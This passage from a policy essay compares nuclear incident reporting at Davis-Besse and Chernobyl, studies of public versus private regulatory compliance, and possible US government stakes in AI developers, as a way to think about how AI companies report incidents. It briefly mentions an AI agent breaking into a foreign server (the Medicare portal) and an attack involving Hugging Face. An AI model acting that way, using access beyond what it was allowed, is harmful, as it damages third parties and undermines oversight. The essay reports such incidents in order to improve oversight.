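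The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout these years, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. Its regional office was busy with plants that had worse records, and the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant during the refuelling of 2000. Giving good performers less scrutiny is a reasonable use of scarce staff as long as the ratings are right. FirstEnergy's rating depended partly on its own figures and partly on inspections that had missed the problem.

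According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC and the industry agreed in 1993 that a leaking nozzle was unlikely to cause serious corrosion because someone would notice the leak first. People did notice signs of a leak, but they didn't connect them with the vessel head.

A resident inspector can therefore see evidence of a problem without understanding it, and the same could be true of an evaluator placed in an AI company. To use what they saw, the inspectors at Davis-Besse needed a list of signs to look for, a specialist to call, and time to follow up on something that broke no rule. The NRC has since improved its inspectors' training, but it rejected GAO's advice to develop ways of spotting early signs of declining safety because it thought this would involve it in managing the plants. The NRC also complained that GAO had overlooked how heavily the agency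 must rely on plant owners for complete and accurate information.

### What the false answers cost

The NRC could fine an owner up to $120,000 per violation per day, but it seldom imposed fines close to that limit. In fiscal 2003 it proposed fines totalling $120,000 for two owners that had failed to give it complete and accurate information.

FirstEnergy's penalties were much larger but took years to impose. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running. Juries later convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor.

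Whether such penalties would deter a company depends on how much it gains by avoiding an inspection. In 2000 FirstEnergy spent about $23 million on replacement electricity during a 42-day shutdown. If an early inspection had required another shutdown of that length, avoiding it would have saved about the same amount. With penalties of $33.45 million, giving false answers would save the company money on average if the chance of being caught was below about 69 per cent.

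The long shutdown after the cavity was discovered cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, many times what it could have saved by avoiding the inspection. Managers who knew about the cavity would therefore have had a strong financial reason to stop the reactor. The managers more likely believed the reactor head was sound and misled the NRC to avoid an inspection they considered pointless. A large penalty after an accident does little to deter people who don't expect an accident. Penalizing false statements, whether or not harm follows, gives them a reason to check what they write.

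### What the designers of Chernobyl's reactor knew

Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a graphite core and water flowing through it to cool the fuel. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going. When more of it turned to steam, the water absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and make still more steam. Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, which sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore increase the reactor's power before reducing it.

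The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. An emergency shutdown quickly slowed the reaction when the equivalent of about 30 rods were in place, but accelerated it for the first eight seconds when there were only 7. Operators had to keep a minimum of 15, but their procedures described this as a way to keep power evenly spread and did not indicate that the emergency shutdown might fail below it. Operators also had no gauge showing the current number. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

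These findings come from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, by a safety group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints a 1991 Soviet commission report that traced how much designers and officials had known before the accident.

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at the Leningrad plant released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But when a ministry commission studied the reactor's safety the following year, the institute responsible for scientific supervision of the design said these reactors needed an additional, faster shutdown system. The Soviet commission took this as evidence that the experts already knew the design was at fault, but nobody told the managers of the other RBMK plants.

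In late 1983, tests during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania showed that the rods could speed up the reaction. Tests on Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, found the same effect. The supervising institute warned that the effect could be extremely dangerous and proposed redesigning the rods. In 1984 the chief design organisation told every RBMK plant that it planned to let operators fully raise no more than 150 rods and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. It did not explain why, and the limit never entered the operating procedures.

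The limit was also badly chosen. According to the Soviet commission, operators could have obeyed it with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, far below the minimum of 15. An engineer who knew the reason for the limit might have noticed this. Because nobody explained it to the plants, their staff had no way to check the limit and no reason to press for it when it failed to appear.

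The Soviet commission gives two accounts of why the designers did not tell the operators about the danger. It says in one passage that they had realised the full danger, and in another that they never calculated the consequences and did not understand that the flaw could lead to disaster. The second is more plausible, because the IAEA's group also found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. But the designers did know what needed fixing, since they announced the main improvements less than six weeks after the accident.

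A frank warning would also have exposed other failures. The reactor violated many of the state's own safety rules, but the design documents listed no violations, so officially there was nothing to warn operators about. The body that supervised nuclear safety was in no position to object because, until 1984, it was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Chernobyl's operators worked for another ministry, so a warning had to pass between ministries even though the state owned everything involved.

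The operators made serious mistakes of their own. On 25 April 1986 they began to lower the reactor's power to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. From about 7 a.m. to 1.30 p.m. too few control rods were in the core, and their procedures required them to shut the reactor down. The electricity dispatcher then asked them to postpone the test, and they kept the reactor at half power for about 11 hours. Later they could not reach the planned power but went ahead with the test anyway. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer at the time of the accident, disputed part of the group's technical account in an article in Nuclear Engineering International.

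### How Sweden found out

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at about 1.24 a.m. on 26 April 1986. In the first hours, the plant's managers told their superiors that the reactor was intact and that the crew was pumping water into it. Most of the available radiation meters could show no more than about 3.6 roentgens an hour, and managers reported readings in that range as the true level. The level near the reactor was thousands of times higher. A report to the party leadership that day said there was no need to evacuate anyone. The authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant, about 36 hours after the explosion.

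The false readings show how a simple report can mislead. The number 3.6 was easy to send and understand, but it was only the top of the instrument's scale. If the form had included a question about whether the needle was at its maximum, officials would have known that the true figure could be anything above 3.6.

The radiation cloud from Chernobyl brought the accident to the world's attention (Marples, 1986). On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Measurements elsewhere in Sweden and the wind direction then pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident, but that evening the state news agency announced it in a few sentences.

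The fallout gave Sweden evidence of the accident that did not depend on trusting Moscow. But the alarms at Forsmark took two days to sound, and they could show that a reactor had released radiation but not why. The corrosion at Davis-Besse released no radiation, so no instrument outside the plant could have detected it. An AI agent that breaks into a server abroad can also leave traces there, but Australia had no comparable alarms monitoring the Medicare portal.

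The cause of the accident took much longer to emerge. In August 1986 Soviet experts gave a long technical account at a meeting in Vienna. They blamed violations by the operators and did not mention the control rods. The IAEA's safety group found this plausible and relied on it in its first report. Analysts in other countries then tried to reproduce the explosion in computer models. Some could not match the published timing of the power surge, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. In 1992 the safety group revised its judgement and accepted that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule. Outsiders could question the Soviet account because it contained enough data to test.

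### The two cases along the reporting chain

The corrosion at Davis-Besse is easier to compare with the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods than with the explosion there, because the corrosion and the flaw were both hidden dangers that someone could have corrected.

| Step | Davis-Besse: the corrosion | Chernobyl: the flaw in the rods | Chernobyl: the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Staff and inspectors saw acid, rust and a higher leak rate; nobody saw the cavity until March 2002 | Tests in late 1983 revealed it | The crew knew of an explosion at once, but not its extent |
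| Judging it reportable | The leak was below the limit, and cleaning became routine | Experts called it dangerous, but many thought the conditions would never arise | Managers insisted that the reactor was intact |
| Sending | FirstEnergy wrote that the reactor met the rules | The plants heard of a planned limit, without the reason | Moscow received readings that were far too low; other countries received nothing |
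| Reading | Some NRC staff doubted the answers, but their estimate left out corrosion | Operators had no way to see why the limit mattered | Officials at first relied on the reports |
| Acting | The NRC dropped its order and accepted a delay | Nobody introduced the limit or replaced the rods | Evacuation after about 36 hours |

Pressure to keep producing electricity affected both plants. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC found many signs that FirstEnergy had put production before safety. The company had let its timetable for restarting the reactor determine how much acid workers could remove. For over ten years, mainly because of the cost, it had put off a modification that would have made the nozzles easier to inspect. At Chernobyl, the regulator was too weak to resist similar pressure, according to the IAEA. Both a private owner's desire for revenue and a state ministry's need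 to meet its targets can make a shutdown unwelcome.

Regulation was weak in both countries. The NRC was a separate agency with the power to close Davis-Besse, but it failed to use what it knew. The Soviet regulator lacked the independence to enforce the rules. FirstEnergy's employees misled the NRC, but other reactor owners could read the agency's bulletins about cracked nozzles. Soviet officials, by contrast, kept the causes of the Leningrad accident from people running the same kind of reactor.

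State ownership may have made some of this worse, because the same government designed, ran and supervised the reactors. It had little reason to fine itself, and no plant could turn to a rival manufacturer. An official involved in the Soviet reappraisal told Nuclear Engineering International that one institution's "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" had led to arrogance. Yet a state can own a power company and still have an independent regulator supervise it, and can let journalists and courts question both.

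France and Japan were both more careful than the United States about cracked nozzles, the problem that nearly caused an accident at Davis-Besse, although their reactors had different kinds of owner. France's reactors belonged to a state-owned company, and the French authorities required extensive inspections of the nozzles at every refuelling, years before the NRC wrote to FirstEnergy. Japan's power companies were mostly private, and Japan replaced the vessel heads it considered most at risk even though nobody had found cracks in them.

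Two cases cannot isolate the effect of ownership when so much else differs. Suppose that state ownership adds $O$ to the chance that an operator withholds a danger, secrecy adds $S$, and a weaker regulator adds $W$. If production pressure was the same at both plants, the difference between them is

$$O + S + W.$$

Even if someone could measure this total, ownership might account for all of it or none of it. $O$ could even be negative if managers of a state-owned plant had less to gain from avoiding a shutdown and the other two factors were large enough to outweigh this.

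The choice of cases is also a problem because both plants are famous for something that went badly wrong. If 5 per cent of private operators and 20 per cent of state-owned ones hid serious dangers, picking one notorious case from each group would turn up a hidden danger in both. The same would happen if the percentages were reversed. Estimating $O$ requires many private and state-owned operators under the same regulator, including those that reported their problems honestly.

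## Public and private enterprises as reporters

American environmental law covers thousands of public and private operators that do the same work under the same regulator. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2016) uses records kept under that law to compare how often each group broke the rules and how often regulators punished them. Many of the violations were failures to test or report, so the study is better evidence about ownership than two famous accidents are.

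### The same rules for both kinds of owner

For the Clean Air Act, Konisky and Teodoro examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they examined 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Of these utilities, 89 per cent were public. They chose these industries because public and private facilities operate similarly; a public hospital, for example, runs much like a private one. They used regressions to compare facilities that were similar in size, past violations, county income and several other respects.

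| Measure | Public facilities compared with private ones | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: breaking any rule during the year | 9% more likely | Unlikely |
| Air: serious violations, usually of pollution limits | 20% more likely | Unlikely |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | Unlikely |
| Water: missed monitoring and reporting | 29% more | Unlikely |
| Air: any sanction after a violation | 1% less likely | Quite possibly |
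| Air: a fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Unlikely |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | Possibly |

The monitoring figure matters most to a government that depends on reports. A utility commits a monitoring violation when its staff take too few water samples, analyse them badly, or report a problem late. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations better evidence about management than health violations, which a polluted river can also cause. The 29 per cent is the gap as a share of the average for all utilities. The gap is larger when public utilities are compared with otherwise similar private ones, because the regression coefficient of 0.55 implies that they commit about 73 per cent more violations ($e^{0.55} \approx 1.73$).

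Missed tests can also hide health violations. If two utilities each exceed a limit ten times, and one skips a fifth of its samples, that utility will probably find only eight and look cleaner. The true gap in health violations may therefore be wider than 14 per cent. GAO found in 2011 that state agencies also report fewer violations to the federal regulator than they should. Konisky and Teodoro assume that this underreporting affects public and private utilities equally, and think that any bias would favour the public ones.

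The differences are real but modest. A public utility commits about 0.18 more monitoring violations a year than a private one, or one extra every five or six years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, the difference in violations was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier study of water systems, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its results as broadly consistent with their own. Public operators may also take on places that no private company wants, which county statistics capture only partly. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions.

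Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is political. A private utility can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, but a public utility's manager has to persuade elected politicians to raise prices or find the money. Regulators also have weaker threats against public utilities, since they can't close a town's only water supply, and a fine falls on the residents the law is meant to protect. Public bodies also have powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over a dam's environmental effects and then got an exemption from Congress.

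About 95 per cent of the public water utilities belonged to local governments, so fines from state or federal agencies took money from those governments. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the same treasury pays and collects the fine.

### Deaths that stop at the limit

To make officials take accidents seriously, China's government began a programme in 2004 that set each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling would hold back the promotions of the province's officials. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that in every category, reported death totals clustered just below the ceiling and far fewer fell just above it.

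Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 annual reports fall within a few deaths of their ceilings. If nobody had adjusted the figures, roughly half would be on each side. Chance alone would put 80 or more below the ceiling less than once in a billion times. Accidents are also too unpredictable for officials to stop one or two deaths short of the limit so often merely by shutting dangerous workplaces for the last weeks of the year. Fisman and Wang call the pattern suggestive of manipulation, which seems about right.

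The programme may still have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, though some of that fall could have been only in the reported figures. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to expect inspectors both to improve safety and to manipulate their performance measures.

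False figures can also mislead a government about which officials to promote. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) studied Chinese mayors who had to enforce the one-child policy. The mayors' own reports of their performance predicted who won promotion, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not. The researchers think the government meant to reward merit and underestimated how hard the reports were to verify. A ministry that ranks the managers of its enterprises by the incidents they report could make the same mistake and promote those who report least.

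These studies are about officials rather than companies, but coal mining allows a rough comparison by owner. In China's official statistics from the early 2000s, small township and village mines had several times as many deaths per tonne of coal as large state mines. Some small mines hid deaths, for example by paying families to stay silent, so the true gap may have been larger.

State ownership isn't necessarily the cause. Large mines had more machinery and usually more money for ventilation. Measuring deaths per tonne also makes them look safer, because each worker produces more coal. Suppose a large mine has one death per million tonnes and produces 1,000 tonnes a year per worker, while a small mine has five deaths per million tonnes and produces 200 tonnes per worker. Each mine then loses one worker in 1,000 every year, so the jobs are equally dangerous.

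Many of the small mines formally belonged to villages, and some had local officials among their investors, so they weren't simply private either. In 2005 the central government ordered officials to give up their shares in coal mines, since an official who profits from a mine has a reason to protect it from inspectors. The coal figures are therefore better evidence of how large and small mines differ than of how public and private ones do.

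### What an owner can see

Economic theory gives a reason to expect better information from state enterprises. Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig (1990) and Klaus Schmidt (1996) built models in which ownership determines who has inside knowledge of a company. A government that owns a company can see its costs in the accounts, while one that only regulates it has to rely on what the owners choose to reveal. A state owner can also replace managers who mislead it without proving a violation in court.

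The inside information a government gets from owning a company is not a decisive argument for state ownership in either model. In Shapiro and Willig's model, a politician with selfish aims can use the information to pursue them. In Schmidt's, a government that can see that a company needs more money to keep producing finds it hard to refuse, and managers who expect this make less effort to keep costs down. A government that doesn't have this information about a private company is more likely to let it suffer for its inefficiency.

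Both models are about costs, which show up in the accounts, but dangerous behaviour may not. The owner of an AI developer could see the electricity bill for a hacking test and learn nothing about what the agents did during it. But an owner can send in its own engineers and ask for the logs, which California can't demand under SB 53.

The opposing arguments concern what a state owner would do with the information. When a treasury fines a company it owns outright, the money returns to the treasury. The manager may not suffer unless the ministry also cuts their pay or ends their career. The ministry also has its own reasons to keep an accident quiet, because an accident at a plant it supervises reflects badly on the ministry too.

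The Hungarian economist János Kornai described another weakness, which he called the soft budget constraint. State enterprises in socialist countries expected the government to cover their losses, so losing money did not threaten their survival. If the government will cover a fine, the fine does less to deter managers from hiding a fault. But they also have less reason to hide one, because the government will pay for the repair and the lost production. If Davis-Besse had been state-owned, its managers might have found it easier to admit that the reactor needed an inspection, at least if their electricity targets allowed a shutdown.

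Managers may hide good results too. Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output, a practice that economists call the ratchet effect. A factory that could make 120 units against a target of 100 did better to report 101 than to reveal its real capacity. Something similar could happen with safety. If a ministry allows a plant 40 incidents a year and tightens the limit whenever the plant does well, a manager who had only 20 might report 39 by counting minor faults as incidents. Managers are unlikely to invent deaths for this purpose, but they can more easily relabel near misses. A fixed ceiling discourages figures above the limit and a ratchet discourages figures far below it, so a plant that faces both may report nearly the same number however many incidents it has.

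### When a state manager conceals

These forces can offset one another. As before, hiding an event pays when its benefit exceeds the chance of discovery times the penalty ($b > q \times s$). Let $b$ be $10 million and the full penalty $60 million.

| Enterprise | $q$ | $s$ | $q \times s$ | Decision when $b = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Reports |
| State-owned; the manager bears half the penalty | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Conceals |
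| State-owned; the owner also discovers more | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Reports |
| State-owned; the owner discovers more but acts on only half of it | 0.25 | 30 | 7.5 | Conceals |

With the penalty halved, the chance of discovery has to rise above one in three before the state manager reports. The state could easily achieve that as owner, since it can read any file it likes. The condition in the last row is harder to meet. If the owner discovers half of all hidden events, it has to punish more than two-thirds of those it discovers, or the manager is still better off concealing them. A ministry that would share the embarrassment may well punish too few.

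Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public violator of the air rules than a private one. If this leniency cut the expected penalty by the same proportion, the private firm's 12 would become 9.6, just low enough to make hiding worthwhile. But the expected penalty in this example was already close to that threshold. With a penalty of $100 million, a 20 per cent cut would not make hiding worthwhile.

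A soft budget can restore the incentive to report. Suppose half the benefit of hiding an event comes from avoiding the cost of a shutdown, but the state would cover that cost anyway. Then $b$ falls to 5, and even the manager who faces a one in five chance of discovery and half the penalty will report, because the expected penalty of 6 is greater than 5.

The inequality also does not specify who learns of the event. A manager may tell the ministry that owns the plant, and the ministry may tell nobody else. Such a report is little more useful to an outside regulator or a foreign government than no report. At Chernobyl, designers and officials knew about the defect in the control rods, but the operators did not.

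### Which AI developers belong to a state

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all private enterprises in the sense that no government controls them. Some state money has gone into these companies. For example, MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, but a small investor has no right to read incident logs.

A few governments own AI developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, develops the Falcon models, and China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, has trained its own language models. Neither is among the leading frontier developers.

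China's best-known developers are harder to classify. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) uses the term "state-corporation fusion" for countries whose governments have a large presence in private markets through investment funds and state enterprises. It places China in this group because the government has significant influence over many leading technology firms. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, Chinese authorities created an average of 238 government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. During a regulatory crackdown from 2020 to 2022, state entities also took seats on the boards of some technology companies.

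Influence of this kind hasn't stopped the Chinese government from punishing companies. During the same crackdown it fined Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That is far more than any American state has threatened to fine an AI developer for failing to report. But the government was asserting control over a private company that had become very powerful, and it might be gentler with one of its own enterprises.

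*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) discusses reports that the Indian government might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. These arrangements differ greatly in what a government can learn from them.

| Tie to the state | Example | What the government could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake without a board seat | US stake in the chipmaker Intel | About as much as any shareholder |
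| "Golden share", with a veto over some decisions | U.S. Steel | What the company must disclose to get those decisions approved |
| Seat on the board | Some Chinese technology companies | Board papers and answers to a director's questions |
| Full ownership | Technology Innovation Institute | Anything it asks for, if it knows what to ask |

Even a government seat on OpenAI's board would not have helped much with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the early warnings, so the board probably received no reports about them. A government director would have learned of the attack at about the same time as the company's executives.

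### What came of the American talks

The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The article's examples make chips, steel or magnets, or mine minerals, and none develops AI models. The largest stake is in Intel, at about 10 per cent for up to $8.9 billion.

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI developers too, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give citizens a share of the profits from AI. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to a US sovereign fund (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to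 give the US government*). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks.

The administration was divided. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later got the job of designing a process for incident reports, said in September that he hoped the government would not take stakes in AI companies. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump, asked about stakes in the two companies in a later interview with TIME, answered "I might".

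By early December the talk had produced no announced stake in either company, and attention had moved to the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. CoinGape's *White House Backs Trump's Idea of a US Government Stake in Nvidia* (2026) reports that White House officials said on 1 December that people should take the idea seriously, but that the administration had not yet raised it with the company.

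A 5 per cent government stake in OpenAI would hardly weaken fines. If the government fined the company $600 million, its own shares would lose about $30 million of value, and other owners would bear the remaining $570 million. The larger problem would come when officials had to decide whether to restrict a model. In the autumn, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make the stake worth $70 billion. Officials would know that an order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund $7 billion.

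Kalash warns that a state which owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it. He proposes placing the shares in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with its voting rights capped or suspended. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also remove the main advantage of ownership in Shapiro and Willig's and Schmidt's models, which is inside information about the company. A fund that can't question managers would learn little beyond what is public, and the government would still have a financial interest in keeping quiet about the company's problems.

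Kalash's other suggestion is more useful for reporting. In return for public computing power, contracts or energy, a government could ask for researcher access, safety tests and copies of safety documents held in escrow, where a third party keeps them until an agreed event. Such a condition could require incident notices and logs directly, without the government needing to own shares.

Partial ownership could also discourage other companies from reporting. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government would be a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". If the government owned part of OpenAI but not of Google, Google might hesitate to tell it about an unreleased model or a weakness it had found in OpenAI's safeguards. Altman's proposal would avoid this problem among the largest developers, because the government would own the same share of each. But the government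 would still have an interest in the value of the whole industry, and smaller companies in which it owned no share would have reason to worry.

The government's existing stakes will probably face some outside scrutiny. Democrats in Congress, who will control both chambers in 2027, have asked for documents on several of the stakes. They are concerned that these holdings could influence permits and other regulatory decisions. A stake in an AI developer would raise the same concern.

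### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a 2024 essay that the US government would bring frontier AI development into a single national project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects government control to grow gradually through shares, subsidies, contracts and vetoes.

A single project would solve some of the problems that competition creates. Its teams would have no commercial reason to hide a near miss from one another. Officials could impose one definition of an incident and one way of searching for it, so figures from different teams would be comparable. They could also read the logs without a subpoena. A warning about a shared weakness could reach every team on the day someone found it, if the project's secrecy rules allowed it.

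But yardstick competition would be impossible, because the government could no longer compare the project with anything. If the project reported one incident per million agent runs, there would be no rival reporting 11 per million to make officials suspicious.

They would also lose the chance that a competitor finds a shared fault first. Suppose four developers use the same faulty test environment, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the fault in a given month. If they search independently, the chance that at least one notices is

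$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76.$$

A merged project with one security team and one method of searching would have a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault. Employing four times as many people would bring the chance back to 76 per cent only if they searched in different ways. Real developers are less independent than the formula assumes, because they share suppliers and copy each other's methods. Even so, having several developers proved useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face led to discoveries at three competitors. In a merged project, the first team to find the fault would report to managers responsible for all the other teams.

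Employees would be in a weaker position too, because a researcher who left the only project would have to leave the field or the country. If the work were classified, speaking to a journalist could be a crime.

A state can create some competition within government. The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and each reviews some of the other's work. An AI project could likewise keep two teams with separate staff, models and monitoring software, and let an outside inspectorate compare their reports. The teams would also need separate directors, because a single director could settle any disagreement before the inspectorate heard of it.

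Other governments would probably lose the most if a state owned the developer. Australia's parliament could question an OpenAI executive because the company wanted to keep doing business there, and OpenAI apologised in public. A national project would have no foreign customers to lose, and its owner could treat a break-in abroad as a military secret. The European Union could try to fine the project. A fine from the owner's own treasury would only move money within the state, while an EU fine would take money out of it, though the owner might refuse to pay.
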